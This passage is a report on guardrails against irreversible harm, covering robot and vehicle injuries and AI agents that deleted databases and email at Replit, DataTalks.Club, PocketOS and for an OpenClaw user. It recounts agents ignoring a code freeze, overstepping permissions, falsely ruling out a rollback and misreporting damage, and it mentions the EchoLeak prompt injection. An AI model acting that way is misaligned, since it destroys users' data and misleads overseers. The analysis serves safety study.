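On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching more than 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

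Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after such a collision, which usually makes sense after a minor scrape because a stopped car can block traffic or cause another crash. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were still visible on a side camera.

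The human driver caused the first impact, and the Cruise car had very little time to avoid the second. The car then dragged the woman as it drove on. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realized that there had been some kind of impact and would have checked before driving on. The published findings describe the car's movements in much more detail than the woman's injuries, so they don't show how much of the harm each stage caused. But the dragging was the easiest stage to prevent, because the car had already stopped.

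A guardrail that only prevented collisions could not have helped once the collision had happened. The car also needed a rule to stay still after a collision until it or a remote supervisor could account for everyone nearby. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles that November so they would stay still in similar circumstances. A test with a dummy lying partly under a stopped car could have revealed the problem earlier, if someone had thought to test what the car did after a crash.

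Staying still can also be the wrong response. The die-casting robot stalled against its victim and kept pressing, and a car that stops on top of someone may need to move under rescuers' direction. The right response after contact depends on where the person is, so the machine has to measure that.

### Broken instruments and injured patients

A count of equipment failures would have missed both the crash in Tempe and the dragging in San Francisco, because no mechanical breakdown caused either. Surgical robots provide a larger test of how well such counts track harm. A surgeon at a console uses them to control small instruments inside the patient's body. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) analyzed 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 through 2013.

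| Type of report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Device malfunction | 8,061 | 75.9% |
| Patient injury | 1,391 | 13.1% |
| Death | 144 | 1.4% |
| Other or not stated | 1,028 | 9.7% |

Reports about robotic surgery averaged about 550 per 100,000 procedures between 2004 and 2011, then reached about 1,000 in 2013. But reported injuries and deaths stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 from 2007 onward. A hospital watching only the total could have concluded that robotic surgery had become nearly twice as dangerous. Changes in reporting habits may explain part of the difference, and all these rates are probably too low because many events go unreported.

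Malfunctions can hurt people. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7 percent of the reports, and electricity arced from instruments in 10.5 percent. Alemzadeh and colleagues also found 160 reports that described an injury but were labeled "malfunction" or "other." In about a tenth of all events, the team had to restart the robot, switch to another surgical method or reschedule the operation. A robot that shuts itself down when it detects a fault still leaves the patient in the middle of surgery.

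Injuries, deaths and switches to another method were 2.2 times as common per procedure in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynecology and urology. This doesn't show that the robot performed worse in the first group, because those operations are more complex and the number performed is an estimate. But a single malfunction rate for the whole machine would hide where patients were most at risk.

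Alemzadeh and colleagues summarize another study that started from the harm instead. In it, Manoucheri and colleagues examined 50 injuries and deaths in robotic gynecology and attributed 14 percent to technical failures and 21 percent to operator error. The other 65 percent were not directly related to the use of the robot. Fifty cases from one specialty can't establish the proportions for surgery in general, but they suggest that most of the harm would still occur with perfectly reliable equipment.

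A recent review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still describes the 2016 analysis as the most comprehensive source of adverse-event data. Newer records also contain many equipment problems. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found that hardware failures during surgery made up 56 percent of 546 reported events in robot-assisted hip replacements. Manufacturers need those reports to fix their machines, but patient outcomes are a better guide to what a guardrail should prevent.

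### The right movement and the wrong act

Surgeons decide what surgical robots should do and programmers decide what factory robots should do, but a general-purpose AI model running a robot makes more of those decisions itself. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* that the language models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 sent low-level movement commands directly to robots in 2026 evaluations. Earlier systems mostly used language models to choose among skills or write programs that other software carried out. The models are still worse at handling objects than at other tasks, but the robots they run can attempt jobs that nobody programmed them to do.

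Traditional robot safety defines a set of dangerous physical states, such as an arm overlapping a person or a grip above a certain force, and keeps the robot out of them. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, argue that this definition is too narrow. One of their examples is a robot that hands a whole blueberry to a one-year-old, who could choke on it. The same movement, at the same speed and force, would be harmless if the recipient were an adult, so no limit on position or force can separate the two cases.

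Harm can also come after a robot has finished a task, or from a combination of actions. A robot that leaves a blanket on a space heater may finish its job and leave well before a fire starts. A robot that cleans a kitchen with bleach and then ammonia can pour each one without spilling and still fill the room with toxic gas. A guardrail that checks each movement separately would approve both pours. To catch the danger, it would need a record of what the robot had already used and information about how the two chemicals react.

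Kim and colleagues, whose two-gate design for a household robot came up earlier, similarly note that a purely physical safety filter can't recognize when handing over a knife is dangerous. They also explain that physical limits remain necessary because software that reasons about the meaning of a situation can misread the scene and can't intervene in real time to prevent a collision.

Even success can be hard to measure. Gao and colleagues describe a robot told to wash a cup and put it away. The robot could complete every movement and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness has to be measured separately. A dirty coffee cup is only annoying, but the same mistake with a baby's bottle or a cutting board used for raw chicken could make someone ill.

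The evidence on factory robots, including the 41 deaths Layne reported and Ohio's 1,076 claims, comes from harm to real people. The household examples of the blueberry, the blanket and the knife are hypothetical, and Sinha and colleagues say they are discussing notional systems. Tests on staged or simulated scenes can measure whether a guardrail recognizes such a hazard, but they can't establish how often it would arise in people's homes. The examples are plausible enough to justify precautions, since choking and toxic gas are dangerous whatever causes them, but they don't yet justify ranking household hazards by frequency.

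One of their examples actually happened in 2020, when a Roomba robot vacuum recorded a woman on the toilet. The Roomba was much simpler than the robots they have in mind, but a bumper sensor or a force limit would have been equally useless, because the harm came through the camera.

Existing injury records may also be slow to show harm of this kind. Layne could find a death only if its description included a word such as "robot," and the Ohio study relied on a similar search. If a child chokes on food that a robot served, the hospital may record the food and the child's age but not the robot.

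## AI agents whose safeguards did not cover the damage they did

Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted the databases of three organizations and a large batch of one woman's email, without any attacker tricking them. Each user had given instructions meant to prevent such a deletion, but each agent had permissions that allowed it. Most of the details come from the users, some of whom were angry or embarrassed when they wrote, though the service providers confirmed the main facts in two cases.

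### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from plain-English requests. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent then deleted the production database, which held the app's real data. According to SaaStr, the database included 1,206 executive records and about 1,200 company profiles.

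The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. Lemkin gave it eleven times in capital letters, but no software blocked changes. The freeze depended on the same model doing the work, so it was not a guardrail by the definition used so far. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin tried again to freeze the code on July 20, and the agent broke that freeze too.

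The damage was possible because Replit then used a single database for both development and the live app, so an agent testing code could reach real data. Lemkin had assumed they had separate databases. He could have checked by adding a made-up record during development and looking for it in the live app.

The agent's messages wrongly ruled out a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved version. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. If he had trusted the messages, he might have given up on data that still existed.

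Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and promised to separate the databases. According to Replit's current documentation, changes made during development no longer directly modify live data. That protection works even if the agent ignores an instruction. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which includes an experimental rebuild of the event, notes that nobody had attacked the agent.

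### An old file at DataTalks.Club

On the night of February 26, 2026, an AI agent deleted DataTalks.Club's entire online course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. The agent was helping to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Alexey Grigorev, who was supervising the agent, published a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

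The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems. Terraform keeps a list of everything it manages in a "state file," and its destroy command deletes whatever is on that list. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without the list, Terraform started creating duplicates of systems that already existed. He noticed how many it was creating, stopped the process, and told the agent to find the duplicates so that it could delete only those.

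He then copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. It soon proposed running the destroy command, saying that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them cleanly. This sounded sensible to him, so he let it run. But the state file now described the course platform, and Terraform deleted the platform's database, network, servers and automated backups.

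The main safeguard was Grigorev, but he was judging the agent's explanation, while the harm depended on the contents of the state file. Terraform can show what a destroy command will delete before anyone runs it, and that preview would have included the production database. Earlier that evening, a surprisingly long list had made him stop the first mistake.

The agent also had access to far more than its task required. Grigorev had put the new website into the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had recommended keeping the two separate.

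AWS found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see from his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and an automated job restores one copy of the database every night to check that it works.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

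PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing changes. It tried to fix a login problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the production database. Founder Jer Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

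Crane had project rules, and Cursor supplied its own. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against destructive "git" commands that the user hadn't requested. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, but the agent had deleted the database by sending a request to Railway's servers. The rule's wording didn't cover that, though a sensible employee would have understood that its purpose did.

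The request and the key that authorized it are better evidence than the reply, which Crane treated as a confession. A language model can generate a plausible explanation afterward without any reliable record of what produced the action.

That key, known as a token, was in a file unrelated to the agent's task. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. He complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the creation process hadn't made the right choice obvious. Testing the token on a disposable volume would have shown that it could delete volumes, whether or not narrower tokens were available.

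Railway had a guardrail against accidental deletion. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website, as people normally did, had 48 hours to undo it. But the agent used the API, which lets programs send requests directly, and deletions made that way took effect immediately.

A customer had already run into this gap eleven days earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how two volumes were in conflict and the customer deleted the wrong one through the API. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the website and that the deletion was permanent. The forum later automatically marked the thread as solved. The report was a warning that came while there was still time to fix the problem, as the valve failure at Davis-Besse was before Three Mile Island. It also shows that the same harm can happen without an AI agent.

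At first Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup. He spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers arrived to collect cars. Railway later recovered the database from its own systems, but that couldn't undo Saturday's disruption. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that Crane and the hosting company both said the data had been restored. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour window now also covers the API.

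### The instruction OpenClaw lost

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems behave as people intend. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to her email. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots of what happened next.

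A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, software such as OpenClaw replaces earlier text with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account this removed the instruction to wait. The agent began moving messages to the trash in bulk. She told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

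Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* mentions hundreds of deleted emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a conference speaker who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. But one command in the screenshots excluded recent messages and anything on a keep list. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. People can usually recover deleted emails from the trash for a while, but none of these accounts establishes whether Yue did.

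The agent didn't need permission to move messages for the job Yue had described, since it could suggest deletions with read-only access. She had used the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, but that inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction. A read-only trial on a full-sized inbox could have shown whether the instruction survived compaction. Yue wasn't certain that compaction was the whole cause. She had tried to remove instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

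The agent later wrote an apology and a message stating that it had saved a rule to get approval first. That rule might last longer than an instruction in a conversation, but it still works only if the model follows it.

### What 290 reports add

Four well-known events can't show which failures are common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from issues on the code-sharing site GitHub, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

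Of 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues classified 158 as incidents, with confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack. The other 83 described weaknesses without a demonstrated impact. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

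The study divides causes among the model, the user and the "harness," the software that carries out the model's requests and applies guardrails.

| Where the cause lay | Specific cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | Action that did not match what the user wanted | 130 |
| | Instruction not followed | 56 |
| | Prompt injection | 21 |
| Harness (218 reports) | Guardrail failure | 147 |
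| | Fixed rules that did not suit the task | 130 |
| User review (105 reports) | Automatic approval | 80 |
| | Approval request that did not make the effect clear | 31 |

A report can have several causes, so the rows add up to far more than 290. Guardrail failures were involved in about half of the reports and prompt injection in 7 percent. Protecting an agent only against prompt injection would not have addressed the causes of most of these reports.

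The 21 reports probably understate prompt injection. Most of the sample comes from people who noticed a problem and chose to write about it, and a deleted project is easier to notice than a stolen password. In 8 percent of the incidents and exploits where the user's awareness could be determined, the user remained unaware. Security researchers reported those cases, which typically involved secretly copied passwords or keys.

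The labels also depend on a judgment about responsibility. When a model deletes the wrong folder and the harness doesn't block it, an analyst can blame either or both. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, to address the gaps they identified, and their categories emphasize problems a filesystem could help with. Another group might divide the same reports differently, though this doesn't make the counts wrong.

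In 28 reports, instructions had disappeared from the model's working text, which Yue believed had happened to hers. In 38, the model had an instruction and ignored it, and some reports involved both. A more obedient model would help with ignored instructions but not with missing ones.

### Why a command's text doesn't show its effect

Many harnesses compare each command with a list of patterns before running it. A match can block the command, allow it or make the harness ask the user. Zhong and colleagues found 120 default rules in the version of OpenAI's Codex they examined and 122 in VS Code Copilot.

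A command's effect depends on its wording, the program it starts, the files that program reads and the account it runs under. A developer might type the same short command every day to test a program, but its effect can change whenever somebody edits the program or its settings.

The command that deleted the DataTalks.Club platform would have targeted the duplicates if the newer state file had been in place. A filter that checked only the command's text could not have distinguished the two situations, so it would have had to block the command in both or allow it in both. A filter could have flagged the PocketOS request because it contained the word "delete," but the request identified the volume by a code of letters and digits, which didn't reveal that the volume held live data.

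Different commands can have the same effect, so blocking particular wording doesn't reliably prevent the harm. The study found 52 reports in which filters missed a command's effect, and 77 in which a harness applied its rules to its own file-handling tools but not to commands that could reach the same files.

Another 41 reports involved sandboxes, which limit the files a command can reach. A sandbox controls access directly, without interpreting the command's wording. But it can block legitimate work, and it can't protect the files inside it that the agent needs to change. These three counts also overlap.

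Filters can still be useful because they need few resources and can stop common accidents. The sample can't show how often they work, because people rarely file a bug report about a deletion that a filter prevented.

### When approval becomes automatic

An agent that asks the user before each risky action may need hundreds of approvals in a session, and many users turn the requests off. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, or 28 percent. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

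The figure of 80 isn't enough to estimate how much automatic approval raises the risk. That would also require knowing how many people use it without trouble and how much work their agents do. If most heavy users approve everything automatically, 28 percent could even be lower than expected.

Leaving the requests on also has limits, because in 31 reports the request didn't give the user enough information to judge what would happen. A person who sees only a command has much the same difficulty as a filter. Grigorev was paying attention and could see the agent's reasons, but he needed to see a list of what was about to be deleted.

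### How much users got back

Among the incidents and exploits whose recoverability Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40 percent were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23 percent and partial loss in 17 percent. Partial losses included work the user hadn't yet saved to a version history. Of the rest, 31 percent were easy to reverse, and 29 percent took substantial effort to reverse, such as restoring from backups.

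The 40 percent isn't the chance that an agent's mistake will be permanent. It leaves out cases with unknown outcomes, and people who fix a problem quickly have less reason to report it. It also includes demonstrated exploits as well as actual incidents. It covers files on users' own machines, whereas the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS deletions involved data held by online services, which sometimes keep copies that the customer can't see.

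Those three deletions looked permanent at first, but all three organizations got their data back. An analyst who relied on Crane's first post would have recorded three months of bookings as lost. A report written soon after a deletion may therefore overstate the permanent loss unless somebody updates it.

Users cannot rely on an agent's messages to learn about damage. Among cases where the study could determine the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent and gave false information in 11 percent. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10 percent of those whose awareness was known found out only later. A 48-hour undo window like Railway's might already have closed by then.

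## Defining irreversible harm and recording where it occurs

Choosing a guardrail based on evidence starts with deciding which harms people can undo. A yes-or-no answer is too coarse, because some harms can only be partly undone. PocketOS recovered its database, but its customers had already spent a Saturday without their bookings, and recovering the data couldn't undo that disruption.

### Grading what people can undo

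The table gives typical answers to these questions for five examples: Can anyone restore the former state? How long would it take, and what would it cost? Who bears the loss in the meantime? Will somebody notice while there is still time to act?

| Example | Can the former state return? | Time and cost | Who bears the loss meanwhile | When someone must notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited file under version control | Yes, from the saved version | Seconds, at almost no cost | Whoever needs the file | Before others build on the bad edit |
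| Deleted database with a backup | Yes, up to the last backup | Hours or days of staff time | The company and its customers | Before the backup expires |
| Leaked password | Only in part, since a new password can't recall what a thief has read | Minutes to change, perhaps months to investigate | The people whose data the account holds | Before a thief uses it |
| Sent email | No, though a correction may help | Minutes to correct, plus the cost of anything it revealed | The recipient, or anyone the email describes | Before it goes out |
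| Crushed hand | Often only in part | Months of treatment, sometimes lifelong disability | The worker | Before the force does damage |

These answers can change with circumstances. At first, the only PocketOS backup its founder could reach was three months old. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) distinguishes an optimistic cost, based on the lowest-cost recovery that could succeed, from a pessimistic cost, based on the worst way a recovery plan could turn out. The pessimistic cost is the safer basis for a guardrail, because a backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work.

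*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes. The lowest is for actions that change nothing. The second is for actions whose effects the agent can undo exactly, and the third is for those whose effects it can compensate for at a limited and known cost. The fourth is for actions whose effects are hard to recover from, usually because another person has to help, and the fifth is for those whose effects are irreversible.

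In this scheme, exact restoration is possible only if somebody has a full record of the former state, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A private file under version control can meet all three conditions. The DataTalks.Club database failed the second, because only Amazon's staff could reach the surviving backup. A leaked password and a sent email fail the third. The scheme is for software, but a permanent injury would clearly belong in its top class.

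Sources disagree about whether a sent email is irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate programs through their screens, treats a mistaken notification as something a cancellation message can make up for. Waghmare and Sufi class any message deliberately sent to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it. The email's contents matter more than its category, because a second email can correct a wrong meeting time but can't make the recipient forget a stranger's medical history.

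Severity needs a grade separate from reversibility. Nobody can unsend a birthday greeting that went to the wrong person, but the mistake hardly matters. A hospital might fully restore its records after a day's outage, yet patients who needed them that day could have suffered lasting harm.

### When undoing causes a second loss

Restoring a former state can destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files that a second writer sometimes changed after the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work every time. A merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the later work when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When both changes were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

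Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a database. Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added later. The database then looked as it had at the start, so a test that only compared it before and after would have passed. A recovery test should therefore include some legitimate work done after the mistake and check that it survives. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims about recovery, so the results show that such losses can happen, but not how often.

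### Listing the actions that can cause irreversible harm

The list of dangerous actions should start from everything the system can do, including what nobody expects it to do. For an AI agent, that means checking its tools and the accounts they can use. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, as opposed to reading or analyzing it, grew from 27 percent of use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads and couldn't see whether agents called the tools.

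Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer. A browser can display a weather forecast or, if the user is logged in to a bank, send a payment. So the list needs a separate entry for each important thing the agent could do with such a tool and the accounts available to it.

Labels supplied with the tools are a useful start but need checking. MCP, for example, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared such labels with their own draft ratings for 481 tools and found differences in 118. For 20 tools, a policy based on the labels would have skipped an approval that the draft ratings required. The draft ratings are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, agreeing with 75 and giving a higher class to 67.

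Much of this uncertainty comes from facts that a tool's name doesn't reveal. In another of their tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. A sensible default is to treat an action as irreversible until somebody has undone it on a disposable copy, under the conditions in which the agent will work. *POLAR* (2026) goes further and has software work out the recovery steps before anyone approves the action.

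Steps that are harmless on their own can also combine to cause irreversible harm. Reading a customer list does no damage, and neither does sending an ordinary email, but an agent that does both can leak the list. At DataTalks.Club, copying an old state file did no damage until the agent ran the destroy command. To find such combinations, a designer can take each irreversible harm, ask what must be true just before it happens, and look for earlier actions that could make it true. The same method works for the household robot that pours bleach and then ammonia.

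Waghmare and Sufi tested a guardrail that, once an agent has read data, requires approval for any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of 2,158 benchmark runs, some of which contained prompt injections. They could identify the action involved in 29 successful attacks, and the guardrail would have requested approval for all 29. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have requested approval for 18.

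The extra protection added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, although each rule produced about 1.6 requests per run. All 11 additional catches came from treating a web page visit as a possible leak, since the address an agent requests can contain stolen data. The recordings can't show whether a user would have refused, and a tired user might have approved the leak.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

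Published incidents can't show how common such actions are, because they leave out ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers ordinary use through a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the service that connects customers' software to its Claude models. Claude classified each call using the instructions and conversation that came with it.

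About 8,000 of the calls, or 0.8 percent, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, so the figure counts actions that can't be undone, whether or not they did any harm. Eighty percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. Seventy-three percent of the calls appeared to involve a human in some way.

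Anthropic's 0.8 percent is consistent with the 40 percent of cases that Zhong and colleagues classed as unrecoverable, because Anthropic's figure is a share of everything the agents did, while the 40 percent is a share of reported trouble only. The 0.8 percent also fits Stein's finding that most use involves tools that change things, since many of those changes are file edits that people can reverse.

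The percentages are estimates because a model did the classifying. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, but they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found one who wasn't there, so the 73 percent is an upper limit. Small errors also matter a lot for a rare category. If Claude had wrongly labeled 0.4 percent of the reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would make up half of the 0.8 percent labeled irreversible.

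Anthropic also had to judge each call in isolation because it couldn't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it could miss harm that builds up over several steps. The text of a call may not show whether a backup exists. Some calls were probably simulated. Anthropic couldn't tell whether financial trades really went through, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests.

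A low rate per call can add up over a long job. If every call had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55 percent chance of making at least one irreversible call. This is only an illustration, because real calls aren't independent and the risk varies with the job. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls, such as those that edit code repeatedly, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample. An agent that answers customers' emails could have a much higher rate.

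The three headline percentages also don't show how the categories overlap. About 200,000 calls came from agents with no visible safeguard, 25 times the number of irreversible calls. Those agents could have made all of the irreversible calls or none of them. The share of irreversible calls that had a safeguard would be more useful for choosing a guardrail than any of those three percentages.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in its own coding tool, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20 percent of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 percent for people who had used the tool around ten times.

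Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That's plausible, but Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the change may be people adjusting their settings. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, and next most often because it was slow or doing too much. Interrupting can stop an agent that is slowly going wrong, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A high interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that users would stop an irreversible action in time.

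### What to record

When an agent causes harm, investigators need to know more than which command it ran. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides possible causes into the system's design, the circumstances in which it worked, and errors in how it handled information or chose actions. The paper also lists records that would help investigators tell these causes apart. Four of these records are especially useful for locating irreversible harm.

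| Record | What it can help establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State before, during and after the action | What changed, and whether a repair is complete | The old state file that replaced the current one at DataTalks.Club |
| Permission used, and how the agent got it | Whether narrower access would have prevented the harm | The PocketOS token that its founder had created to manage web addresses |
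| Everything the model had read | Whether an instruction was missing, ignored or planted by an attacker | The instruction to wait that Summer Yue believed her email agent had lost |
| Exact version of the model and its software | Whether an update caused the problem, and what to use when rebuilding it | An April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users |

The earlier state has to be recorded before the action, because afterward there may be nothing left to copy. It also helps to keep the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working toward an answer, because it can reveal a false assumption. However, Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace doesn't always reflect how the model arrived at its action.

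EchoLeak, a weakness in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed, illustrates the value of recording where harm occurs. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Public accounts don't establish whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognized them as foreign and followed them anyway. Marking outside text more clearly would address the first problem, while the second would require training the model to resist such instructions or limiting what it can send. Logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and the output could help determine which problem occurred.

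The log also has to be independent of the agent, which may misreport what it did. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for an agent recorder, calls for capturing what actually crossed the network and protecting the record from later changes. Otherwise, an agent with permission to delete files might delete its own log. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares ordinary agent logs to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and proposes adding evidence from hardware that the operator doesn't control. That evidence would help show which system wrote the log, but someone still has to decide what the log should record.

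### Counting near misses

Near misses reveal paths to harm before anyone gets hurt, but people have little reason to record them if no harm resulted. After the Texas City explosion, the oil and chemical industries adopted a system with a separate category for near misses. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, describes the system's four tiers in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022). Tier 1 covers the most serious releases of material or energy, including those that kill someone or start a fire costing at least $100,000. Tier 2 covers lesser releases, Tier 3 covers near misses, and Tier 4 tracks how well the plant keeps up its precautions.

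When a relief valve opens because the pressure is too high, that counts as a Tier 3 event even if the valve works perfectly, because something upstream went wrong and the valve might stick next time. By the same reasoning, an agent's log should include deletions that a guardrail blocked and deletions that a user reversed in time.

CCPS also counts dangerous conditions found during an inspection, such as a disabled interlock. These are hazards rather than near misses. An access token that can delete a production database is a similar hazard. Hazards belong in the records, but mixing them with near misses would make it harder to tell whether agents were attempting more dangerous actions.

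According to CCPS, companies that start a near-miss reporting program often see an early increase in reports because people become more alert and report more. A later increase may warn of a serious accident. Counting automatic blocks separately from voluntary reports would help distinguish the two, because a block enters the log whether or not anyone reports it. Dividing the counts by the number of actions would also show whether the agents had become more dangerous or were just taking more actions.

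The severity scores in the CCPS guide can be the same for reversible and irreversible harm, so reversibility needs its own entry. The guide assigns an event 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of several categories. An injury that keeps an employee off work gets 3 points, so a chemical burn that heals in a week could get the same score as one that permanently disables a hand. One employee's death gets 9 points, as does a fire that costs between $10 million and $100 million. These scores may be adequate for comparing companies, but someone looking for irreversible harm would have to go back to the individual cases.

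Not all of this information needs to be public. API's *Recommended Practice 754*, the oil industry's version of the system, describes Tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for national reporting and keeps Tiers 3 and 4 for use within each plant. A similar division could make companies more willing to record their agents' near misses, though outsiders would be less likely to spot patterns across companies.

### How much to keep, and for how long

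Aircraft recorders have had problems with both what they record and how long they keep it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) followed two Boeing 737 accidents in which the recorders didn't capture enough about the airplane's motion and control surfaces. Investigators had been unable to determine a probable cause for either accident when they asked for better recorders. The rule eventually required newly built airplanes to record 88 kinds of measurement.

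A cockpit voice recorder can also overwrite the evidence of a near miss before anyone saves it. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up to land on a taxiway where other airplanes were waiting. It came down to 100 feet and flew over two of them before climbing away. The recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it had recorded over the approach before the airline learned how serious the event was. A crash usually cuts the recorder's power and preserves the sound, but after a near miss the airplane may keep flying until the recording is overwritten.

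The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extends the recording time to 25 hours on new aircraft. The agency put the extra cost at no more than $5,209 per recorder. Buying new recorders for the existing fleet would cost about $25,000 each, or $582 million in all, compared with $151 million for upgrading the aircraft expected over the next 20 years. Including adequate recording from the start is much cheaper than adding it later, and the same is probably true of software.

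Thirty-seven commenters raised privacy concerns about the longer recordings. Some feared that pilots would speak less freely, which could cause accidents. The FAA replied that its rules bar it from using the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licenses, but acknowledged that it doesn't control what airlines do with recordings they hold. Companies that log employees' conversations with AI agents face a similar problem. Workers who expect their boss to read everything may switch to a tool that keeps no records.

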